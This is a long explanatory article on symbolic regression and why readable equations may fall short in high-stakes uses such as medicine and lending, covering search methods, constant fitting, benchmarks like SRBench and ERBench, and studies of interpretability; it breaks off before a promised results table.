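# Symbolic regression in high-stakes decisions: why a readable equation is not enough

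## What is symbolic regression, and why are its equations called interpretable?

Symbolic regression searches for both the form and the constants of an algebraic formula that fits a set of data. The analyst supplies measurements (for example, the age, blood pressure and outcome of each of several thousand patients) and a list of building blocks, or primitives, such as addition, multiplication, a logarithm and the measured variables. A program assembles formulas from these primitives, compares their output with the data, and returns one or more short formulas that fit well. Physicists and engineers use the method to look for laws in experimental data, and medical researchers use it to build risk scores. For example, the thesis *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia, 2025) mentions an equation that researchers derived from electronic health records to predict which patients have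 hypertension that resists treatment. In both fields, much of the appeal is that people can read the resulting equation.

An example from physics, used in Makke and Chawla's (2023) review *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression*, shows how symbolic regression differs from ordinary regression. The example starts with a table of experiments on pairs of charged particles. Each row gives the two charges, q₁ and q₂, the distance r between the particles, and the force F between them.

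An analyst who chooses linear regression decides in advance that F = θ₀ + θ₁q₁ + θ₂q₂ + θ₃r, and the computer finds the four constants. The result is easy to follow. If θ₃ is negative, for example, the force falls as the particles move apart. But the model is wrong, because the true force depends on the product of the charges and on the square of the distance, and no choice of constants lets this equation reproduce that relationship.

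A neural network would fit the table much better. Its form is also fixed, because the analyst chooses the layers and training only adjusts the numbers inside them. *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics* (2025) classes it with linear models for that reason. With enough adjustable numbers, a network can still approximate almost any continuous function. But its formula is made of weighted sums inside nonlinear functions inside further weighted sums, and nobody can spot an inverse square by looking at the weights.

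Symbolic regression, when it succeeds, returns F = kq₁q₂/r², which is Coulomb's law, with k close to 8.99 × 10⁹ in standard units.

Given data pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), the usual aim is to minimise the sum of squared errors Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ, θ))². In linear regression the analyst supplies f, and only the constants θ vary. In symbolic regression f also varies, over every formula that the primitives can build. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and the constants 1 and −1 are enough to build every polynomial in x with whole-number coefficients. Udrescu and Tegmark (2019) point out in *AI Feynman* that the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, so trying them all in order could take longer than the age of the universe. Practical programs therefore search selectively, most often by mutating and recombining promising formulas, and they favour short formulas over long ones that fit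 only slightly better.

### A formula as a tree

Most of these programs store a formula as an expression tree. Coulomb's law, written out as k × (q₁ × q₂) ÷ (r × r), becomes:

```
           ÷
         /   \
        ×     ×
       / \   / \
      k   × r   r
         / \
       q₁   q₂
```

The ends of the branches hold variables and constants, and every other node holds an operation. To evaluate the formula, the program works up from the bottom. It multiplies the charges, multiplies the result by k, squares the distance, and divides. The formula's expression size is the number of nodes in its tree, which here is nine (four operations and five variables or constants). Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, uses the same count by default, so 3.2 + x₁ has size 3.

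The number of nodes depends on the primitives. If squaring is a primitive, the right-hand branch needs two nodes instead of three, and Coulomb's law shrinks to eight nodes but computes the same values.

Researchers commonly judge how readable a formula is by its size. *GENSR* (2026), for example, uses the number of symbols in an equation to measure interpretability. But Cranmer argues that the simplest expression is the one its user finds easiest to interpret, which varies from user to user. For example, a dilogarithm (a special function from advanced calculus) looks commonplace to some particle physicists but very odd to someone who studies fluids. PySR, the program Cranmer's paper describes, therefore lets users define complexity themselves.

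### A short history

Symbolic regression is older than the computing power that made it practical. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces it to BACON, a program from the 1970s and 1980s that rediscovered simple physical laws by checking for constant ratios, products and differences among measured quantities. John Koza's *Genetic Programming* (1992) popularised the approach that still dominates the field, in which a population of expression trees evolves through mutation, recombination and selection. Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, brought symbolic regression to wide attention. They filmed a chaotic double pendulum and ran a search on its angles and velocities. The program returned about ten equations of different sizes, and they picked out the equation for the pendulum's energy by hand. Their software, Eureqa,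 became a popular scientific tool. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, developed a different method, SINDy, for systems that change over time. It starts from a library of candidate terms and uses sparse regression to keep the fewest that describe the motion accurately. Udrescu and Tegmark's AI Feynman used neural networks to detect symmetries that break a hard problem into easier ones. It found all 100 of the equations they took from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, while earlier public software had found 71. Cranmer released PySR as open-source software in 2020, and it remains a standard tool. In a comparison in *AutoSINDy* (2026), PySR was the best method overall and recovered the correct form of all nine test systems. Some newer methods use large language models to propose candidate equations.

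### Three things that "interpretable" can mean

Much of the field uses the definition given by Makke and Chawla, that a model is interpretable if the relationship between its input and output "can be logically or mathematically traced in a succinct manner". They then restate this more loosely, saying that models are interpretable "if expressed as mathematical equations". *Turning Time Series into Algebraic Equations* (2026) repeats the definition almost unchanged.

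The looser version cannot be quite right, because a neural network is also a mathematical equation, as Rowan and Doostan (2025) note in *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*. The word "succinct" excludes neural networks. The definition does not require the model to be true. Makke and Chawla call the linear model of the electric force interpretable, and it does fit the definition, although it is physically wrong.

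The definition describes readability, meaning how easily a person can take in a formula as written and follow it from input to output. Most of the field uses "interpretable" in this sense. Rowan and Doostan reviewed sixteen works on symbolic regression and related methods to see how each used the term, which they often had to infer from context. All sixteen relied on sparsity, that is, compact expressions built from familiar functions. Eight also relied on what Rowan and Doostan call transparency, the ability to look at an expression and infer how it behaves over a wide range of inputs. Both criteria concern readability. Only two of the sixteen works required an understanding of the physical mechanism.

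Auditability is a different property, which a model has if someone can check its stated numbers against a standard outside the model. Coulomb's law is auditable because a physicist can compare the fitted k with the accepted value. But the comparison requires knowing what the constant stands for and what its units are, and a short formula may not reveal either. Schmidt and Lipson had compact equations for their pendulums but conceded that they could not be certain of the constants' units, because a single constant might combine several masses and lengths.

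Knowledge of mechanism also requires an account of why the relationship holds. King separates phenomenological equations, which summarise a regularity and predict new data, from mechanistic ones, which connect the regularity to the entities and causes that produce it. Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of light from hydrogen is phenomenological. It was short, and anyone with a spectrometer could check its numbers, but quantum mechanics did not explain it until decades later.

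Claims for symbolic regression often shift between these meanings. *DeepPySR* (2026) says that a cardiologist needs "the mechanistic factors" behind a risk score, then offers a human-readable expression to meet that need. The expression may well be useful, but being able to read it does not show that its terms are causes. Whether short formulas explain anything is also disputed.

Some of the physics in the double pendulum result may have come from the people who designed the search. Schmidt and Lipson reported that their algorithm found physical laws without prior knowledge of physics, but Hillar and Sommer (2012) disputed this in a comment that *Science* had declined to publish. They proved that the scoring rule, as they read it in the supplementary material, gives every candidate formula the same score once a system has more than two variables. They then worked out what rule Schmidt and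 Lipson had probably used, and argued that it had consequences of Hamilton's equations or Newton's second law built into it.

### What a decision-maker asks

Auditability tends to matter most to people who have to act on a model. Deng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Auditable Unit-Aware Thresholds in Symbolic Regression via Logistic-Gated Operators*, argue that medicine needs more than readable models. Clinicians and regulators, they write, also regularly ask at what values a model's decision changes, which physical units those values are in, and how close they come to published guidelines. A short formula can leave all of these questions unanswered.

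A doctor may follow every step of a formula's arithmetic and still not know when to intervene. Suppose a formula predicts a patient's risk of death from mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat) and lactate (a substance that often builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen). The hospital acts when the predicted risk is at or above a decision threshold. If the threshold is 20%, the decision boundary is the set of all combinations of pressure and lactate at which the formula gives exactly 20%, so the pressure at which to intervene usually depends on the patient's lactate. A simpler kind of rule switches at a cut-point, a single value of one measured variable, such as a pressure of 65 mmHg. Deng and colleagues propose adding gates to the list of primitives. A gate is a term that switches on or off as a variable passes a cut-point, so the cut-point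 appears in the formula as its own number.

That number may not be in the original units, because programs often work with standardised values, which are measurements minus the average in the training data, divided by the standard deviation. If the average pressure were 80 mmHg and the standard deviation 15, a cut-point of 65 mmHg would appear in the formula as −1. Someone would have to convert −1 back to mmHg before comparing it with the reading on a bedside monitor.

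A model's cut-points can be compared with those that professional bodies publish. In the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, 65 mmHg is a familiar target for mean arterial pressure. A clinical reviewer will respond very differently to a model that switches at 64 mmHg than to one that switches at 90 mmHg, even if the two predict equally well. Engineers have reference values too, and Deng and colleagues give the example of percolation thresholds in ceramic composites, the points at which there is enough conducting material for current to pass through.

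### How researchers measure accuracy

An equation's readability matters little if it predicts badly, and studies tend to use the same few measures of how well a model predicts. For models that predict a quantity, the usual measure is R-squared (R²), which is 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²/Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)², where ŷᵢ is the prediction for case i, yᵢ is the observed value, and ȳ is the average of the observed values. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, 0 is no better than predicting the average every time, and a negative value is worse than predicting the average.

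Suppose a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, death, for 100 patients. Ten die, and the model flags 20 patients as high-risk, including 8 of those 10. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag, here 78 of 90, or about 87%. Both depend on the decision threshold. Lowering it flags more patients, which tends to raise sensitivity and reduce specificity.

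Two further measures cover all thresholds at once. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The second measure uses precision, the share of flagged patients who have the outcome (8 of 20 here, or 40%). The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises how precision changes as sensitivity rises. AUPRC is most informative for rare outcomes, and guessing gives a value of roughly the share of patients who have the outcome, 0.10 in this example.

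Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in five of the patients it assigns a 20% risk will have the outcome. A good AUROC does not guarantee good calibration, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. Halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model does not change the AUROC, but a patient whose true risk is 30% is now assigned 15%, which is below a 20% threshold for treatment.

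## How does the search arrive at a compact equation?

Finding the best formula for a dataset is NP-hard, as Aldeia notes, so no known method is both certain to find it and fast on large problems. Most programs therefore use genetic programming, which evolves formulas over many rounds. PySR is a convenient example because Cranmer published its whole procedure and default settings.

### Genetic programming step by step

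PySR starts by generating random three-node formulas, by default 1,000 in each of 40 separate populations. It scores each formula, usually by its mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the formula's output and the observed values.

To choose a parent, the program draws 12 formulas at random from one population and ranks them. It picks the best with probability 0.9. If it doesn't pick that one, it picks the second best with the same probability, and so on down the ranking. It occasionally picks a poor formula, which is useful because poor formulas can contain good branches.

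Choosing formulas by average error can favor one that is mediocre on every case over one that is accurate on a difficult minority. In hospital data, that minority might be the patients who die. Aldeia studied an alternative called lexicase selection, in which the program takes the cases one at a time in random order and, at each case, discards the formulas that do clearly worse than the best.

The program then copies the parent and alters the copy. A mutation changes one part of the tree, such as by swapping × for +, nudging a constant, inserting a node, or replacing a whole branch with a single variable. A crossover exchanges branches between two parents. Suppose the parents are (q₁ × q₂) + r and k ÷ (r × r). If the program swaps the branch q₁ × q₂ with the constant k, the offspring are k + r and (q₁ × q₂) ÷ (r × r). The second is Coulomb's law without its constant. Crossovers make up only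 about 1% of PySR's steps by default.

Each new formula replaces the oldest one in the population, not the least accurate. Cranmer chose this rule because it stops a population from specialising too early in one promising but wrong form. For the same reason, PySR sometimes accepts a mutation that worsens the fit, and does so more often at the start of a round than at the end.

After many mutations (300,000 by default), the program simplifies every formula algebraically and refits its constants. Simplifying more often would make some formulas harder to reach. For example, a simplifier would reduce x × x − x × x to 0, but the original expression is one mutation away from x × x − x × y, which may be useful. Algebraic rules also miss some redundancy, so Aldeia developed a looser method that replaces a branch with a shorter one if the two give nearly the same outputs on the data.

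The search considers a formula's size as well as its accuracy. The traditional approach adds a fixed penalty to a formula's error for each node it contains. PySR instead raises the penalty on sizes that have recently become common in the population, so that it explores short and long formulas about equally. Throughout the run, it records the most accurate formula found at each size and copies some of these back into the populations.

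### Fitting the constants

Early genetic programming drew its constants at random and relied on selection to keep the good ones. A formula with the right form but a bad constant fits the data poorly, so this method discarded many good candidates. Most modern programs hold each formula's form fixed and adjust its constants to minimise the squared error.

How hard it is to fit the constants depends on where they appear in the equation. The expression a + bx² is linear in a and b, so ordinary least squares finds their best values in a single calculation. In x^θ or sin(θx), the constant is inside a nonlinear function, so the program has to approach the best value in steps.

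Suppose a program is fitting the formula y = x^θ to a single observation, x = 2 and y = 8. The right exponent is 3, but the program starts from θ = 2. The formula then gives 4, which is 4 too low. At θ = 2, the output rises by about 2.77 for each unit of θ, so the program adds 4 ÷ 2.77 = 1.44 and tries θ = 3.44. That is too high, and repeating the calculation gives 3.06 and then 3.00.

With many observations and several constants, the step becomes Δθ = (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀr, where r lists the errors (observed value minus output) and J holds the rate at which each output changes with each constant. This is the Gauss–Newton method, the basis of most nonlinear least-squares methods. Operon, another widely used genetic programming system, fits its constants by nonlinear least squares. By default, PySR uses BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that also reduces the error step by step.

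Any method of this kind can stop at the wrong value. If the true relationship is sin(5x) and the program starts from sin(2x), every small change to the constant may make the fit worse, even though a much better value exists further away. The program then records a high error for a formula that has the right form, and probably discards it.

In *When Good Equations Get Bad Scores*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed LLM-SR, a system in which a language model proposes formulas, through 129 problems and refitted the constants of the formulas it had discarded. With refitted constants, an average of 22% of the discarded formulas would have beaten the one the system preferred at the time, and 66% would have in the worst case.

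They then built a better fitting routine. It solves exactly for any constant that ordinary least squares can handle, such as a in a·sin(bx + c), and it starts the remaining constants from several points that produce clearly different outputs. On a set of 200 promising formulas, BFGS with one starting point missed a good fit 70% of the time, and BFGS with several starting points missed 54.5%. The new routine missed 9.5%. (A miss here means an error far above the lowest that any of the tested routines reached, so the true rates could be higher.)

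When Wang and colleagues added the routine to PySR and changed nothing else, the share of equations PySR recovered exactly rose from 2.8% to 8.3% in chemistry and from 4% to 16% in materials science. Their percentages for all four subject areas imply that PySR solved about 5 problems before the change and 15 after. Better fitting clearly helps, but PySR still missed nearly nine in ten of these equations.

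### Choosing one formula

At the end of a run, the program has a list of formulas. It first drops any formula that another one beats on both size and accuracy. The remaining formulas form the Pareto front, along which every gain in accuracy requires more nodes.

PySR picks one of them with a score. Cox, Grundler and Li (2026), in *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow*, give it as −Δlog(MSE)/Δcomplexity, the drop in the logarithm of the error per added node. PySR labels the formula with the highest score "best". Suppose a search on noisy measurements of the electric force ends with these four candidates (the errors are invented for illustration):

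| Formula | Size | MSE | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = 2.1 | 1 | 40 | none |
| F = kq₁q₂ | 5 | 16 | 0.23 |
| F = kq₁q₂/(r × r) | 9 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| F = kq₁q₂/(r × r) + 0.02q₁ | 13 | 0.45 | 0.03 |

The first formula has no score because there is nothing shorter to compare it with. The second adds four nodes and cuts the error from 40 to 16, so its score is ln(40/16)/4 = 0.23. The third adds another four nodes and cuts the error by a factor of 32, so its score is ln(32)/4 = 0.87. The fourth adds four more nodes but barely reduces the error. PySR therefore selects the third formula, Coulomb's law, although the fourth fits the data slightly better. A candidate with 11 nodes and an error of 0.60 would not be on the front, since Coulomb's law is both shorter and more accurate.

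The score is a rule of thumb, and careful users also apply other criteria. Cox and colleagues used PySR to approximate a slow simulation of colliding atomic nuclei. They ran the search 25 times, since different runs can return different equations, and rejected any formula that divided by zero somewhere in the range of their data. Some of the rejected formulas had noticeably better R² values than those they kept. When two formulas were otherwise equal but predicted different surfaces, they chose the one that looked more like the output of a neural network trained on the same data. Human judgement therefore shaped the final equations, but a reader can't tell this from the equations alone.

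### Why programs penalise size, and what a node count leaves out

Short formulas are easier to read and less prone to overfitting. A formula with enough nodes can fit the random errors in its training data as well as the real pattern, and it will then predict new cases badly. In *ERBench*, Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) fitted a polynomial to the first 35 minutes of a cooling object's temperatures. The polynomial was very accurate over that period, but it predicted that the object would later become colder than the room. An equation that PySR found from the same data predicted the later temperatures much better.

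A node count measures only an equation's length. A constant adds one node whether it is 65 or 63.8172, and a variable adds one node whether it is the patient's blood pressure or bed number. A formula that adds millimetres of mercury to years of age gets no extra penalty unless the user imposes rules about units. The count also doesn't distinguish a constant that marks a clinical cut-point from one that only scales the output.

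The penalty can also remove a variable that matters. In one dataset that Cox and colleagues studied, the selected equation used only one of the two available measurements. The two were strongly correlated, so once the equation contained the first, adding the second improved the fit by too little to offset the penalty for the extra nodes. Omitting it may reduce accuracy only slightly, but a reader could easily conclude that the missing measurement has no influence, which the search does not show.

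### Sparse regression and exhaustive search

Some methods do not use evolution. SINDy, the library method for systems that change over time, instead turns the search into a series of ordinary regressions. Brunton and colleagues express the system's rate of change as a weighted sum of the library's terms, Ẋ = Θ(X)Ξ, where the matrix Θ(X) holds the value of every candidate term at every moment and Ξ holds the weights.

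Suppose an object cools towards a room temperature of 20 °C at a rate of dT/dt = 2 − 0.1T. With a library of four candidate terms, 1, T, T² and sin T, least squares on noisy data might return 1.97 − 0.098T − 0.00003T² + 0.01 sin T. The program then deletes terms whose weights fall below a threshold, refits the rest, and repeats until no more terms are removed. In this example, it would end with an equation close to 2 − 0.1T.

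T² takes values in the thousands, so even a weight small enough to fall below the threshold could matter. *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (2026) recommends rescaling the terms first if their magnitudes differ greatly. It also warns that recordings that are too short, too sparse or too alike in their starting conditions can lead to the wrong equation.

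SINDy is fast, but it can only return sums of terms that the analyst included in its library. If the true equation contains T/(5 + T) and the library does not, SINDy will not find that equation, however much data it has.

Exhaustive search instead covers a smaller space of formulas completely. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) introduced a method that generates every formula up to a maximum number of nodes, merges those that are algebraically equivalent, and fits the constants of each one that remains. It cannot overlook a form within that limit, but the limit is low because the number of formulas grows so quickly. *The functional form of galaxy and halo luminosity and mass functions* (2026) applies the method to formulas for the number of galaxies at each brightness or mass. The problem is suitable because the formulas astronomers already use are quite simple. The search starts at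 three nodes and continues until the computation becomes too demanding.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues compared PySR with UDFS, an exhaustive-style program they had developed earlier, on 40 equations from the Feynman lectures. UDFS recovered all 40 with only five data points per input variable. PySR recovered 96.5% with five points per variable and 100% with 80. For short equations, then, exhaustive search has a slight advantage when data are scarce.

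The exhaustive method also replaces the Pareto front for choosing the final formula. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) points out that changing how complexity is counted can change which formulas are on the front. Standard statistical criteria such as AIC and BIC do not solve this problem, because they penalize the number of adjustable constants but not the formula's form. Two formulas with two constants each receive the same penalty even if one has ten more operators.

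The method instead uses description length, the amount of information needed to transmit the data with the help of the formula. A poor fit increases it because the errors take more information to describe. Extra operators, extra variables and constants that must be very precise also increase it. The best formula has the smallest total. This puts accuracy and size on one scale, so nobody has to decide how much accuracy justifies an extra node. But the coding scheme in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* treats all operators equally, so, like a node count, it does not reflect what they mean to the reader.

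### Neural networks and language models

A third family of methods trains a neural network in advance on many synthetic formulas, each paired with data computed from it. The network then proposes a formula for a new dataset in one quick pass, but the new data must resemble the training data. Kahlmeyer and colleagues tested three of these networks on points from y = x². When they shifted the inputs away from the range used in training, the networks quickly stopped recovering even this simple formula.

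Large language models bring general scientific knowledge to the search, such as which variables tend to appear together and what shape a growth curve usually has. In *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three roles for them. In the first, the language model wrote the formulas itself. In the second, PySR wrote the formulas and the language model chose which to keep. In the third, the language model only set up the search by choosing variables, operators, transformations and a maximum formula size. PySR then searched, and fixed numerical rules determined which formulas were kept.

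The third arrangement gave the best overall balance of accuracy, size and stability on 74 Feynman equations and seven harder problems. It was only slightly more accurate than the second on the Feynman equations, but its results varied less between runs. It used 4.1% as many tokens (the units of text that language-model providers charge for) as LLM-SR and 3.2% as many as a similar system, DrSR. When language models wrote the formulas themselves, they did almost perfectly on some familiar scientific forms and failed badly on unusual ones, which suggests that they were recalling formulas from training. The Feynman equations are a weak test for language models because the models have very probably seen them in training.

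A test on real batteries avoids that problem. From early discharge measurements, the system of Xie and colleagues produced

log₁₀(cycle life) = 3.208 − 9.535d + 4.475|0.0411 − d|,

where d is the largest downward shift in the battery's discharge curve between its 10th and 100th cycles, in ampere-hours. On 40 cells that the search had not used, R² was 0.83. The absolute value puts a bend in the line at 0.0411 Ah. Below that point, predicted life falls steeply as d rises, and above it the decline is about a third as steep. An engineer can compare this number with other batteries because it is in physical units.

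In *SymbolicLM*, Yao, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained an open language model with eight billion parameters for symbolic regression, using a collection they built of more than 160,000 equations with matching data and physical descriptions. On test equations from the same collection, their full system reached an R² of 0.906, compared with 0.865 for PySR and 0.615 for GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model working unaided. The trained model alone reached 0.763. It overtook PySR after they added a loop that tests its formulas on the data and prompts the model to revise them.

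The advantage almost disappears on other people's equations. On 119 Feynman problems, Yao and colleagues' system fitted 64.7% within a strict error tolerance and PySR fitted 63.9%, a difference of one equation. Its lead was clearer, 41% to 34%, on a benchmark of known equations rewritten in unfamiliar forms.

### How often do the methods find the right equation?

Two recent benchmarks compare methods on a larger scale. Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) updated SRBench, the field's best-known benchmark, in *Call for Action*. They ran 25 algorithms 30 times on each of 24 datasets, training on 75% of the data and testing on the rest. Twelve datasets were ordinary prediction problems with no known equation. The other twelve came from science, and most had an accepted underlying law.

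No algorithm was best on every prediction problem, and some that did poorly overall ranked first on particular datasets. Most of the top performers fitted their constants with a dedicated optimiser, which agrees with what Wang and colleagues found. The ranking overstates how well the algorithms would do in practice because it uses each one's best test result from 30 runs, and someone with a new problem cannot choose a run by its performance on data that do not exist yet.

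ITEA was the only algorithm to recover an established law from the scientific datasets. It found Leavitt's law, which relates the brightness of certain pulsating stars to the logarithm of their period. Elsewhere, the algorithms usually found an equation that was either longer and more accurate than the accepted one or shorter and less accurate. Aldeia and colleagues note that even the correct law has an R² below 1 when the data are noisy, so a longer formula with a higher R² has often fitted the noise.

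A short, readable formula can fit the available data closely and still be wrong, as a test on Kepler's third law shows. The law says that a planet's orbital period grows as the 3/2 power of its distance a from the Sun. On a dataset of six planets, the closest any algorithm came to this law was 1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78, in standardised values. This formula has ten nodes and an R² of 1.00 to two decimal places. But it would fail on a sufficiently distant planet, because tanh levels off and the formula therefore implies that beyond a certain distance a planet's year hardly gets any longer.

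ERBench tests for this kind of failure. Kahlmeyer and colleagues argue that accuracy within the range of the training data is a poor guide to whether a method has found the underlying law. Testing outside that range is better but can also mislead. For example, x² and x² + log x are almost indistinguishable at large x if the data are slightly noisy. ERBench therefore checks whether a method recovers the exact formula that generated the data, allowing only a constant offset or a constant factor. It includes 10,000 public formulas for developers to practise on and another 1,000 kept secret for the test.

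The table shows results on the secret formulas, averaged over five runs. Overlap is the number of sub-expressions that the true and proposed formulas share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Method | Approach | Recovered | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | Genetic programming | 29% | 0.49 |
| gplearn | Genetic programming | 5% | 0.27 |
| DSR | Reinforcement learning | 0% | 0.28 |
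| E2E | Pre-trained network | 0% | 0.17 |
| Operon | Genetic programming | 0% | 0.13 |
| Linear regression | Baseline | 0% | 0.25 |

Every method ran with its default settings, and tuning might have improved some of these figures. Exact recovery is also a strict standard, since a formula can extrapolate well without being identical to the true one. Even so, two of the methods produced formulas that had less in common with the true ones than those from plain linear regression. Kahlmeyer and colleagues attribute this to long formulas full of incorrect parts, which methods produce when they are rewarded for fitting the data closely.

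Length was the main obstacle for PySR. In a separate analysis of the Feynman equations, it recovered nearly all equations with one to three operators and almost none with more than 13. A formula that combines 15 patient measurements needs at least 14 operators. These results suggest that PySR would rarely find an exact formula of that kind, even if one existed.

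## Can people read these equations, and what does reading them achieve?

Most researchers assume that short formulas are easy to read, and measure readability by counting nodes. Some also weight the operators by difficulty, and a few ask people how readable the formulas are.

### How long is too long?

Aldeia suggests that formulas of more than roughly 10 or 20 nodes may be hard for people to read, and asks whether symbolic regression is worthwhile for problems that only a long formula can fit. The range is a remark rather than an experimental result. For comparison, Coulomb's law has nine nodes, and most of the accepted scientific laws in the updated SRBench have fewer than 20.

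Programs often return longer formulas than that. On SRBench's ordinary prediction problems, most methods produced formulas with fewer than 50 nodes, but some often produced formulas with 50 to 100. *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024) reports median sizes of 50 nodes for Operon and 100 for ITEA on data generated from the Feynman equations.

Other researchers accept longer formulas. *Traffic Modelling and Prediction via Symbolic Regression on Road Sensor Data* (2020) describes a 49-node formula as still acceptable for a human stakeholder. As evidence that its models are easy to understand, it reports that 129 of 200 trees had between two and six levels. Tree depth is another measure of size, and it does not show that a traffic operator could use the formulas.

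A limit of 20 nodes would rule out many medical models. A formula that combines 15 patient measurements, for example, has at least 29 nodes (15 variables and 14 operators). Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2024) argue in *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* that anyone who judges formulas by size must either accept that symbolic regression is useless beyond a fairly small number of variables or count very long equations as interpretable. They prefer to call a model interpretable if a reader can study its parts separately and then combine them, two at a time. By that definition, a sum of 15 simple terms could be easier to understand than a much shorter formula with nested functions.

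### Weighting the operators

A node count doesn't reflect how deeply functions are nested. Both x₁ + sin x₂ and sin(sin(sin x)) have four nodes, but most people would find the first much easier to picture. *Complexity Measures for Multi-objective Symbolic Regression* (2021) argues more generally that limits on an expression tree's size and depth don't reflect what the formula means mathematically.

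Some programs therefore give each operator a weight. In a scheme that Aldeia describes, the complexity of a node is its own weight multiplied by the total complexity of its inputs:

C(n) = cₙ × Σ C(inputs of n)

In Brush, a program that Aldeia helped develop, variables and addition each have a weight of 3 and sine has a weight of 6. The formula x₁ + sin x₂ scores 3 × (3 + 6 × 3) = 63, while the triple sine scores 6 × 6 × 6 × 3 = 648.

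This measure matches intuition better, but it can also score a simple formula as more complex than one that is harder to read. If the program stores x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ as a chain of two-way additions, the sum scores 198, while sin(sin x) scores only 108. Allowing addition to take four inputs reduces the sum's score to 36, although the reader sees the same formula. The weights are also arbitrary, as Aldeia acknowledges. A logarithm has a weight of 5 in Brush and 9 in Aldeia's experiments on simplification.

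The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. In Aldeia's tests on six datasets, the simplification method described earlier made no clear difference to the size of the final formulas, but it reduced their weighted complexity on five.

Operator weights, like node counts, don't account for what the variables mean. *Improving Model-based Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression of Small Expressions* (2019), which focuses on short formulas, acknowledges that real interpretability may well require other measures.

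### Asking people

de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science*, describe a competition that included an expert's opinion. The programs had to predict the next day's COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York State. Majumder, an infectious-disease specialist and one of the paper's authors, rated the best model from each program on a scale from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). The final score combined this rating with accuracy and simplicity.

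The simplicity score was −log₅(s), rounded to one decimal place, where s is the number of nodes in the formula. Growing from 5 nodes to 25 therefore lowers a formula's score as much as growing from 25 to 125, and formulas with 24 to 27 nodes all get the same score.

In a later paper, *SRBench++* (2025), the same group states that size is only one of many factors experts use to judge a model's interpretability. That is plausible, but the competition cannot show how much each factor matters, because it relied on a single expert who also saw each model's accuracy, plots and algorithm name. A high rating might reflect a readable formula, a good fit or a familiar method.

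Another approach is to learn a measure of interpretability from many people's answers to a survey. Virgolin and colleagues, in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), fitted a linear model to survey responses about mathematical formulas. A search program can then use the model's output instead of a node count.

But readers differ in which formulas they find interpretable, so in 2021 Virgolin and colleagues built a system that learns one user's preferences. While the search runs, the user repeatedly sees two formulas and picks the one they find more interpretable. A neural network learns from these choices to estimate how interpretable the user would find other formulas, and the search uses these estimates to look for formulas that are accurate and that the user would find interpretable. In their trial, users tended to prefer the personalised formulas.

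Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues, in *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models* (2024), got the opposite result with a more general version of the system. They asked 42 computer science and engineering students to guide two searches of about ten minutes each, one on house prices and one on the heating of buildings. The students then compared the resulting formulas with similarly accurate ones from searches that had used a fixed measure, without knowing which were which. On average, they preferred the formulas they had not helped to produce.

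The most likely explanation is that the students gave too little feedback. They made barely 50 choices per search, compared with about 100 in the earlier trial, and the network often failed to predict which formula they would pick. Nadizar and colleagues add that the students were not experts in either subject and received no reward. A busy clinician might not make 100 choices either, and a formula tailored to one clinician may not suit the colleague who has to check it.

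### Simplifying a lending equation

Preferring a formula does not show that someone understands it or that it is any good. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) studied comprehension, preference and accuracy together in finance, where lenders often have to give reasons for a decision.

They started from an equation that predicts whether a borrower will default. It multiplies together 42 variables, each raised to its own power, and converts the result to a probability. Nothing in it is hidden, but few people could take it in. They then derived four simpler versions, which they illustrate with a small example:

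z = c × utilisation^1.4 × months employed^−0.9 × age^−0.4

Utilisation is presumably the share of available credit the applicant is using, and c is a positive constant. A positive exponent means that a higher value raises the risk.

The first version is a pruned equation, which drops the variables with exponents closest to zero and keeps the others. Dropping these variables has the smallest worst-case effect on the score. Lumadjeng and colleagues rescale every variable to lie between 0.01 and 10.01, so removing one with exponent β changes the logarithm of the score by at most 4.6 × |β|.

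The directional rule also discards the sizes of the exponents. In the example, they become 1, −1 and −1, and the reader sees a sentence such as "predict default when utilisation is high, employment is short and age is low".

The scorecard turns each variable into a yes-or-no condition, based on whether it is above or below the median in the training data, and awards points in proportion to the exponents. High utilisation is worth 5 points, short employment 3 and low age 1, and the scorecard flags anyone with at least 6. The tally flags anyone who meets at least two of these conditions.

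These rules can give different results for the same person. The scorecard does not flag a young applicant with short employment and low utilisation, who has 4 points, but the tally does because the applicant meets two conditions.

Lumadjeng and colleagues tested all five forms on four public datasets, each with 30,000 to about 395,000 records. The table gives each form's AUPRC, averaged over five random splits of the data. The number in brackets is the form's rank agreement with the full equation (Kendall's τ_b). Without ties, this is the share of pairs of people that two models rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

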